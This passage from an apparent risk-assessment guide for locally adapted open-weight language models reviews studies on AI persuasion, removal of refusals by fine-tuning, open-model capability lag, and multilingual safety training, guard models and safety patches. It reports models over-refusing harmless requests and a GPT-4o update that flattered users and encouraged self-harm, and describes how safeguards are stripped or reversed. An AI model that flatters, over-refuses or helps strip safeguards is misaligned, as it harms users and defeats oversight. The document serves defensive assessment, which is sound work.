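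The smallest model in the second experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, which many laptops can run. The researchers themselves trained it for conversation on 100,000 general dialogues. In that form, it moved opinions by about 6 percentage points.

They then added a second model to choose its replies. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to the conversation so far, $x$, and the reward model $r$ picked the one with the highest predicted effect:

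$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_i}\; r(x,y_i).$$

Selecting replies this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the third experiment, but still behind the most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8. The pooled gain from selection across Llama-3.1-8B and the far larger Llama-3.1-405B was 2.32 percentage points.

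The result shows that a small model can write persuasive replies but doesn't reliably choose them. It does not show that a small model can match GPT-4o on its own, because a version of GPT-4o chose the replies. Fine-tuning the two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues would have avoided the need for a second model, but it produced no significant gain (0.26 points). Copying the method requires either OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company could notice, or another model that can judge replies. It also requires tens of thousands of conversations with a measured change of opinion.

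The assistant in the Hindi case is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Across the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in the same way, the effect rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. One of the smaller models, Qwen1.5-1.8B, took about one twenty-ninth as much computation to train as Llama-3.1-8B. The trend therefore implies an effect of a little over 3 points in English, which is about 2.7 points lower than Llama's effect before selection and roughly half its size. An effect of that size could still do harm if the model talks to enough people.

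A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial persuasive effect remained. Selecting the most persuasive replies reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

### Comparison with newer commercial models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) compared seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered immigration and the minimum wage. In the first, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who took the intended position on immigration by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the increase was 14 points for a conversation and 6 for an advertisement, but the advertisement's figure came from an earlier experiment because a technical fault had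 blanked the video. In the second experiment, the average effects ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These numbers measure something different from the smaller ones reported by Hackenburg and colleagues. A person who moves from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale barely changes the average but may count as a full convert when researchers record only support or opposition. The benchmark also can't show whether the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and frontier models has grown, because its seven models all date from 2025 and none is a small open-weight model.

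The two studies also differ on what makes a model persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to argue with facts and evidence increased their effect by 27% over a basic instruction to persuade. In the 2026 benchmark, the same instruction had no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models considerably less so. A technique that worked on one model may therefore not work on the model a team is using.

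The models in the benchmark agreed to persuade in every conversation of the first experiment and in nearly all of the second, so losing refusals can add very little to this kind of persuasion. Arguing about the minimum wage is a normal part of politics, and refusing to do it would block legitimate use, as it would with phishing emails. Refusals might matter more for requests to incite violence or invent a lie about voting, which neither study tested. As with scams, the reasons to choose a small adapted model over a commercial one are better command of the language and freedom from monitoring.

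### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), used an advertisement on Meta's platforms to try to recruit people outside a survey, offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

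Each conversation started through this advertisement cost $2.64, counting those with only one message. With an advertisement that didn't offer payment, the cost was $3.68. In both cases, running the model cost about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the money went on finding people willing to talk, so a free local model would save a campaign less than 2% of its costs.

The researchers estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, the lowest estimate from 12 experts, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements are also easier to scale, since a month on YouTube could reach 42 million people.

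Written posts can reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation, but they persuade each reader somewhat less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect. Participants had to read the message, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore a post. Neither study tested posting large numbers of messages on social media, which Chen and colleagues say might be more cost-effective than using chatbots.

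### Whether the results carry over to smaller languages

All the persuasion results come from conversations in English, the language in which these models are strongest. A model that writes awkward Hausa would probably be less convincing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models were also more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. A small model can probably supply far fewer facts about a Nigerian state election than about British housing policy. It could make them up, but instructing Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

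Selecting replies would also be harder. A reward model trained on English conversations might work poorly in Hausa. Collecting 56,283 new conversations in Hausa would cost about $135,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues give for an American survey panel, and a Hausa-speaking panel of that size may not exist.

Some differences could make people easier to persuade. They may have less experience with chatbots and fewer fact-checkers in their language. They may also trust a message because it is in their own language, as some recipients of the phishing emails in the Melanesian country did. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences.

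A team could measure how much its model changes opinions on a harmless local question, such as whether to move a market day, but it would need many participants. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 1,100 people per model. (Adjusting for people's initial opinions reduces this number.) Few local teams could afford a study that large. A cheaper check is a blind comparison like the one for scams, in which native speakers rate arguments from the adapted model and the base model for fluency and factual accuracy. This can show whether adaptation has removed the weaknesses in language and knowledge that would otherwise limit the model. It doesn't measure changes in opinion, and people are poor judges of which messages persuade others.

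## Repeating the judgement for stronger base models

The estimates for scams, hate speech and persuasion depend on what small models can do now. Local teams will probably keep adapting the best base model they can run, so the estimates will need revising as base models improve.

### Why a finding of low risk expires

A refusal prevents harm only if the model could have done what the person asked. Little changes when a one-billion-parameter assistant stops refusing to help someone break into a company's network, because its instructions wouldn't work. The same loss would be serious in a model that can guide a person through the attack. As base models improve, they become able to do harmful tasks that last year's assessment doesn't cover.

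In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how this changes with model size. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, both with their safeguards and after removing them. For each version, they estimated something close to willingness times ability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answered by its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The difference between the two versions widened as the models grew. With safeguards in place, the product stayed low at nearly every size, because the larger models knew more but kept refusing. Testing only the released versions would therefore have missed the growing effect of removing the safeguards.

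Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are not enough to establish a general rule. Their knowledge test also uses harmless questions, so if a model does worse on dangerous ones, the product overstates the danger. But each question has four options, so guessing alone earns about a quarter of the marks. This inflates the smallest models' scores most, and the true difference may therefore widen faster than the measured one. Local adaptation usually removes only some of a model's refusals, so these results indicate the most a team could lose rather than what it is likely to lose.

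Stronger base models can also reduce what a local team adds. They probably write the local language better before adaptation, so the team's training improves fluency less, and the free alternatives improve at the same time. But a stronger model may also refuse more requests in that language before adaptation, because it can interpret requests that its predecessor could not, which leaves more refusals for adaptation to remove. A finding of low risk therefore needs to be checked again when the base model improves, since the risk could be higher or lower.

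### How soon stronger models reach a small team

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported that since January, the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

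The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar lag in cybersecurity. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, did not get as far, but an attempt cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

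The true lag may be closer to eight months than four. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It suggests that the public benchmarks underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two. However, the private benchmarks may exaggerate it if the services that host open models run them in a degraded form.

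These figures are for models too large for most local teams to run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI's scores for 2026 allow a rough check of that estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, in the 35-billion-parameter version that Alibaba hosts, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, so by these scores the lag was at least ten months. The uncertainty is large, since the range for the Qwen score is 141 to 151. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on such a card, though compression can make it less accurate.

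Models that run on a cheap phone must lag further behind, and neither estimate covers them. But if the lag for a gaming graphics card stays between 6 and 12 months, a team with one will be able to run stronger models by the end of a two-year project than any that existed when the project began.

In April 2026, for example, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag of 6 to 12 months applied to those skills, models with similar cyber ability would reach gaming cards between October 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from general benchmarks, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat these jumps.

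### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach what it calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model at the High level could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the larger model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

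*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested this. The researchers played a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Then they compared it with o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

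In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, and the researchers judged that its release added limited net new harm.

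Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so training it not to refuse did not improve its performance.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and made OpenAI's conclusion more cautious than it had to be. The comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. In biology, the researchers tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests and treated its performance as an upper limit on what someone could get from the public version by trickery. Nobody outside OpenAI could download that version, and OpenAI could monitor people who used the public one. A person who downloads gpt-oss gains privacy and permanent access even if the model is no more capable than o3. The researchers also warn that their results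 are noisy and that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

The worst-case study concentrated on the larger model and was not meant to cover every kind of harm. The smaller model was the one that recommended rat poison to Hausa speakers, so an official who relied on the study alone would not have learned of that problem.

OpenAI's comparison with its closed model o3 also soon became outdated. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The index measures general ability, not biology, but it suggests that within nine months people could download a model at least as capable as o3. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

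### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help people do laboratory work, which benchmark scores don't show. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

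Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The group with models got further through almost every procedure, however. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

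The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were much lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even so, the result counts against the idea that benchmark scores translate directly into practical help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users of the models did no better than lighter ones.

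Participants in the trial could use the closed models Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which score between 143 and 147 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 passed that range in January 2026, and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model falls within it. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much a novice could have gained from open-weight models in early 2026, assuming that the index reflects the skills that matter in a laboratory.

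The result is much weaker evidence about later models. A weak effect in 2025 doesn't imply a weak effect in 2027, although if mid-2025 models had helped novices a great deal, stronger ones almost certainly would too. Some of the obstacles were errors by the models, which often recommended the wrong materials, and better models may correct these. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. Even with good advice, novices would still need practice to handle cells without contaminating them.

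### When small increases add up

OpenAI's second question compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models already available. If every developer makes only that comparison, each release can pass by being slightly stronger than the last. Let $R_0$ be the risk at the start and $R_i$ the risk after release number $i$. The increases from $n$ releases add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-R_{i-1})=R_n-R_0.$$

Small increases in risk from each release can add up to a large total increase. If each release raised the number of successful frauds by 5%, twenty releases would multiply it by about 2.7. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

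The comparison can mislead even with only two models. Suppose two teams publish equally good Hausa models in the same week, and a fraudster could do as much with either one as with both. Each team can correctly claim that its own model adds no risk because the other is available, even though the two models together added all of the risk.

One reply is to keep comparing each release with the previous best, but also to limit the increase since a fixed date or set an absolute threshold that no release may cross. In an invented example, the best tools available in January 2026 give a fraudster 10 usable answers per 100 requests. The limits are an increase of 5 over the previous best, an increase of 10 since January 2026, and an absolute level of 25.

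| Release | Usable answers per 100 requests | Increase over previous best | Increase since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 26 | 4 | 16 |

All four releases pass the comparison with the previous best. Release C exceeds the limit on the increase since January 2026, and release D crosses the absolute threshold as well. Both added tests therefore detect the trend.

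But they don't show that blocking C would achieve much. Release B is already public and nobody can recall it, so withholding C prevents an increase of 4, not 12. The team behind C could fairly object that it is being held responsible for A and B. An official who sets a rule before any of the four releases could prevent the whole increase of 16 if the rule binds every team, but less if some teams are abroad and ignore it. A builder deciding about one model should therefore give most weight to the comparison with current alternatives, while an official who makes rules or pays for defences also needs the total increase since a fixed date.

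A fixed date also becomes harder to use as defences change. A model from 2028 might write much better scam messages than anything from 2026 but cause less harm because banks have started delaying suspicious payments. To separate the effect of better models from the effect of better defences, an assessor can test the old tools against current defences. This is easier if the reference set consists of open-weight models, since anyone with a copy can run them again, whereas companies withdraw closed models.

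Absolute thresholds suit severe harms best, because the threshold can mark a recognisable change, such as a novice becoming able to create a known biological threat. Losses from scams rise gradually, without such a change, and depend on how many people use a model as well as on what it can do. Ten popular models just below a threshold might therefore cause more harm than one obscure model above it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting thresholds lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because people can strip out the safeguards and add new abilities after release.

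OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss used both an absolute threshold and a comparison, but OpenAI had a large staff and its own training system. A small team can realistically do the comparison itself and rely on others to report whether the base model has reached a threshold.

### Severe misuse and the English original

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack can use the unadapted base model in English. It is just as available as the local version and probably more capable, because adaptation mostly teaches a language, not laboratory work or hacking, and can damage other skills. Much of the scientific literature and software they would need is also in English. The local version's loss of refusals hardly changes this, since determined wrongdoers can remove the base model's refusals themselves. For people who read English, the local version probably adds almost no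 risk of severe misuse.

A model fluent in their own language might add something for people who don't read English well. They could translate each question and answer, but a mistranslated technical instruction can ruin the work, and a long project takes many exchanges. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The trial offers no direct evidence about this group, because Hong and colleagues accepted only people with enough English to follow written protocols. The internet would probably help these people less than it helped the control group, so a fluent model could make a larger difference to them. They would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and nobody has shown that lack of English is what stops people who have all three.

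Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because an attacker may first have to deceive an employee. The attacker could use a locally adapted model to write a convincing message in Estonian and a stronger English-centred model for the technical work. The added risk from adaptation is then better phishing, which a team can estimate as it would for scams, though a single success could cause much larger losses.

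To check the remaining difference, a team could ask the original and adapted models harmless technical questions in the local language, such as how to repair a pump or set up a home network. It could also ask the original the same questions in English and translate the answers. If people with the relevant skills find the adapted model's answers no more useful than the translated ones, the adapted model probably adds nothing to severe misuse beyond what the original did. As base models become more dangerous, most of the added risk of severe misuse will come from the upstream developer's decision to publish them, and little from local adaptation.

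### When to assess again

A team should reassess before publishing a new version, because afterwards it can only warn people and stop distributing the model. It doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change, and accepts simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. Even if the team doesn't change its model, the alternatives will change. A review every six months seems reasonable when frontier performance becomes available on a gaming graphics card within 6 to 12 months. Four developments should prompt a new assessment sooner.

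- A new base model. Results from the old one don't carry over, even at the same size, since the same fine-tuning data made Gemma-3-1B comply more and Qwen3-0.6B comply less. The team should repeat the refusal tests before and after adaptation, and compare the new model with the alternatives available by then.
- Agentic tool use. A model that can browse, run programs or send messages can carry out parts of a task that it could previously only describe. Web browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology tests. The team should repeat its tests with the tools switched on, in a closed environment, and record what the model does as well as what it writes.
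- A capability threshold reported by the developer. This includes reports about a larger model in the same family, because its abilities may reach the smaller ones later. A cautious release can be a signal too. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, citing risks of misuse. The absence of a report is weak reassurance, since Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign in 2025 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed.
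- Better local fluency. The improvement may come from the team's own training or from a new base model, and a refusal test can miss it. Native speakers should repeat the blind comparisons with commercial chatbots and translated text. They should also go back to harmful requests that the earlier model failed to understand, because the new model may comply with them.

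## Deciding how far to rely on upstream safety training

After a local team adapts a model, the upstream developer's safety training protects people only if it covers their language, survives the adaptation and addresses local harms. To stop determined wrongdoers, it must also resist deliberate removal.

### Which conditions hold, and for whom

Models vary a great deal in how well their safety training covers a given language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave leading open-weight models 200 harmful requests in English and versions of them in 59 other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers in English, but 13.7% of its answers to the translated requests were unsafe. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share was 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. An upstream developer's English results are therefore a poor guide to a model's safety in any other language.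 Weak coverage exposes ordinary users to careless answers and makes casual misuse easier, but it makes little difference to determined wrongdoers.

How well safety training survives adaptation matters to the same two groups, and the tests in nine languages showed that it varies just as much. A team can't assume that the training survived in its own model, but it can measure how much did.

Upstream safety training covers local harms only partly. Neuwinger and colleagues rewrote some requests around real local groups, institutions and events. Most models gave fewer unsafe answers to these versions. But when the rest of the wording stayed the same, the local and generic versions often drew unsafe answers on different requests, and fewer than half of the failures were common to both. A test without local references would therefore miss some failures. Ordinary users depend most on upstream training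 covering local harms, because they ask about local food, medicine and customs.

Methods for making safeguards hard to remove matter only against people who try to remove them, and they fail against those people. Ordinary users have no reason to try, and most casual misusers won't. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods.

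Restoring lost refusals helps when people use the model as the team supplies it. A person in a mental-health crisis gets a careful answer again, and a teenager who wanted abusive messages may give up. But someone who controls the weights can remove the refusals again by fine-tuning, or leave out the patch that restored them.

### Choosing a base model after a trial adaptation

The first choice a team makes is its base model. It should compare the candidates' safety after a short trial adaptation on its own data, because testing them only before adaptation can produce the wrong ranking. In the Hindi tests by Hawkins and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B looked safer than Llama-3.2-1B before fine-tuning but complied with far more harmful requests afterwards.

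Comparing three candidates with three random seeds each takes nine short training runs. For small models, the main expense is likely to be native speakers' time. A trial on a thousand examples may not predict the effect of much longer training, so the team still has to test the finished model.

The comparison should also include harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues wrote harmless versions of their harmful requests by changing only the dangerous words. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless ones, while Qwen refused 3.5%. On a second set of requests, GPT-OSS refused 45.1% and Qwen refused 17.0%. These refusal rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but the difference between the models is still large enough to affect the choice.

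### Adding local safety examples to the training data

The team can also mix examples of refusals and careful answers into its own training data. *Aya Model* (2024) compared mixtures with 0.5% and 3% safety data for a multilingual model. Zulu and Gaelic, the two lowest-resource languages tested, needed the higher share. That would be 300 examples in a set of 10,000, though another model may need more or fewer.

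#### The Hausa study

The October 2026 study by Lemofouet and colleagues tested this approach in Hausa. They took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, leaving out four categories they considered less relevant to Hausa speakers, including copyright and white-collar crime. They translated the examples with Google Translate. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of them for fluency, meaning, formality and local setting, and left the other 7,000 unedited.

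The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they applied after SFT, teaches it to favour the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$. For a prompt $x$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

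Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before DPO. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the training responds to the difference, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. This means the formula doesn't directly reward fluent Hausa.

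Google's Gemini graded the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Helpfulness and fluency scores run from 0 to 1, and middling answers get half credit.

| Version | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Fluency on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
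| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Every version got a perfect safety score, so the score can't be used to compare them. Even the untuned model got one, though 96.2% of its supposed refusals were low quality. SFT on all 10,000 examples gave the most fluent refusals, but the model still refused about a quarter of harmless prompts and was no more helpful than before. It also refused to explain how to steal candles, then suggested workarounds.

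Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. The conclusion about DPO is doubtful. After DPO, the model's scores and some of its mistakes, such as answering a question about a millet dish in Chinese, are almost identical to the untuned model's. It seems more likely that DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, or that something went wrong when the researchers combined the two stages.

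More data improved SFT even though the data was uncorrected. Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 16 percentage points, well outside the margin of error of about 9. The extra data did little for DPO, which the researchers attribute to the machine-translated pairs having two safe answers with little contrast between them.

No version was safe, helpful and fluent all at once. The study covers only one model, so others might do better, and it relies on one automated judge. All the training prompts came from a safety dataset, which gave the model little practice with ordinary Hausa questions. A team should probably combine safety examples with plenty of everyday ones.

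#### A broader mixture in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues combined refusals with harmless answers and general instructions. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers replaced the dangerous words with placeholders before having a model translate the rest. They then replaced the placeholders with the right words in each language. They trained several models with SFT, followed by DPO on answers that each model had written itself. The table shows results across many languages, except for the mathematics test.

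| Model | Stage | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| | After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| | After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |

Unsafe answers fell sharply, and by nearly as much in languages missing from the training data. DPO removed most of Llama's additional refusals but left Olmo refusing far more harmless requests than before. Both models got worse at mathematics, possibly because of the quality of the general instructions in the mixture.

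The test requests were generated with the same template method as the training data, so the results may look better than they would on other requests. On a separate multilingual toxicity test, Llama's score worsened from 4.4 to 6.1. On a test of harmless requests, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the researchers' judge classified about a fifth of those requests as harmful.

The dataset is public, so a team working in one of its languages mainly has to pay for computing and for native speakers to check the examples. The team would still have to write its own examples for harms the dataset doesn't cover.

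### Repairing the model afterwards

If a team has already finished its model, it can try to restore refusals without retraining. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, start with the base model and find the direction $v$ that separates its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. They then alter selected weights $W$ in the adapted model:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W).$$

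The patch multiplies the part of each layer's output that lies along $v$ by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the setting for small models, the increase is 20%. Finding $v$ took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and the same patch works on any model adapted from the same base.

Han and Takahashi applied the new safety patch to eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. On a safety scale where 100 means no harmful request succeeded, the average score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the base model's 55.8. The models already refused about 70% of harmless requests that sound risky, and the patch raised this to 72%. An older method, SafetyLock, raised it to 84% and improved safety less. Three of the eight models did worse overall with the new patch. In a group of 27-billion-parameter models, the patch increased refusals of harmless requests by 7.6 percentage points.

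The safety gain is uncertain because it depends on which automated judge scores the answers. All three judges agreed on only 22% of answers, and using just one sometimes turned the average gain into a loss.

The method may also do little in the languages where it is most needed. In Twi, Hausa and Amharic, the models in the August 2026 study showed almost none of the English refusal signal, so increasing it by 20% would still leave very little. A team can check this easily by running its local-language refusal tests with and without the patch. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch protects against people who hold the weights, since they can remove it or reverse its sign to weaken refusals further.

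### Adding a guard model

A guard model leaves the adapted model unchanged, so it can't damage that model's fluency, but the guard itself has to work well in the language. *SEA-Guard* (2026) compared existing guard models in Southeast Asian languages. In the table, the first number is the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct (100 is perfect). The second is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

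| Guard model | English | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 79.5 / 7.4% | 74.3 / 7.7% | 56.6 / 7.4% |
| LlamaGuard-4 12B | 76.1 / 6.9% | 57.8 / 29.5% | 45.0 / 10.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 73.9 / 14.3% | 56.0 / 20.9% | 23.8 / 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 42.2 / 2.0% | 32.7 / 1.4% | 3.1 / 0.0% |

The newer and larger LlamaGuard-4 did worse than LlamaGuard-3 8B in all three languages. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms in Burmese because it flagged almost nothing. The best guard in the table has eight billion parameters, which is too many for a cheap phone that can barely run a one-billion-parameter assistant, and the small LlamaGuard performs poorly in Burmese.

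Regional guards can do better. SEALGuard, a Southeast Asian guard model, had a rate of successful defence 48% higher than LlamaGuard's. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports a test on 169,433 safe prompts, 80,601 unsafe ones and 16,410 attempts to trick a model, in English and nine regional languages. The total equals the size of the whole dataset that supplied the training examples, so a team should check whether the training and test prompts overlap before relying on the result.

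LionGuard 2, a guard built for Singapore, covers local categories of harm and the mix of languages people write there. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that it outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and that adding carelessly translated training data made it worse. Building a guard from scratch doesn't always take a large dataset. The review also describes ConsistentGuard, which outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples.

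Inside an app, a guard can protect ordinary users and frustrate casual misusers, but it offers little against scams made up of friendly messages.

### Hosting the model instead of publishing it

If the team keeps the weights on its own servers, it can require accounts, limit requests, investigate misuse and withdraw a bad version. As *Open Technical Problems* recounts, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

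A limit on requests mainly hinders people who need large volumes of text. In the earlier invented example, the adapted model gave 40 usable answers per 100 requests, so a fraudster who wants 10,000 usable messages would have to send 25,000 requests. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, that would take 25 accounts ten days, and the team might notice the pattern. Few ordinary users would reach the limit.

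To host the model, the team has to pay for servers and for staff who read the language. People without a reliable connection lose access, and monitoring can endanger users who have reason to fear their government. The team can reduce that danger by keeping logs only briefly and restricting who may read them. Hosting also doesn't stop anyone from using the public base model.

### Relying on banks, telecoms and platforms

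A bank that delays a suspicious payment can stop a scam whether a local model, a commercial chatbot or a person wrote the messages. Telecoms companies can block numbers, and platforms can suspend accounts. For organised fraud, these defences are more promising than a model's refusals because they also work against the tools criminals already use.

A small team can't run these defences, but it can help cheaply by giving spam-filter developers sample messages in the local language. An official can require payment delays or pay for moderators. The team should find out what protection already exists before relying on it, because moderation is weak in many languages. None of these defences protects someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice.

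### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

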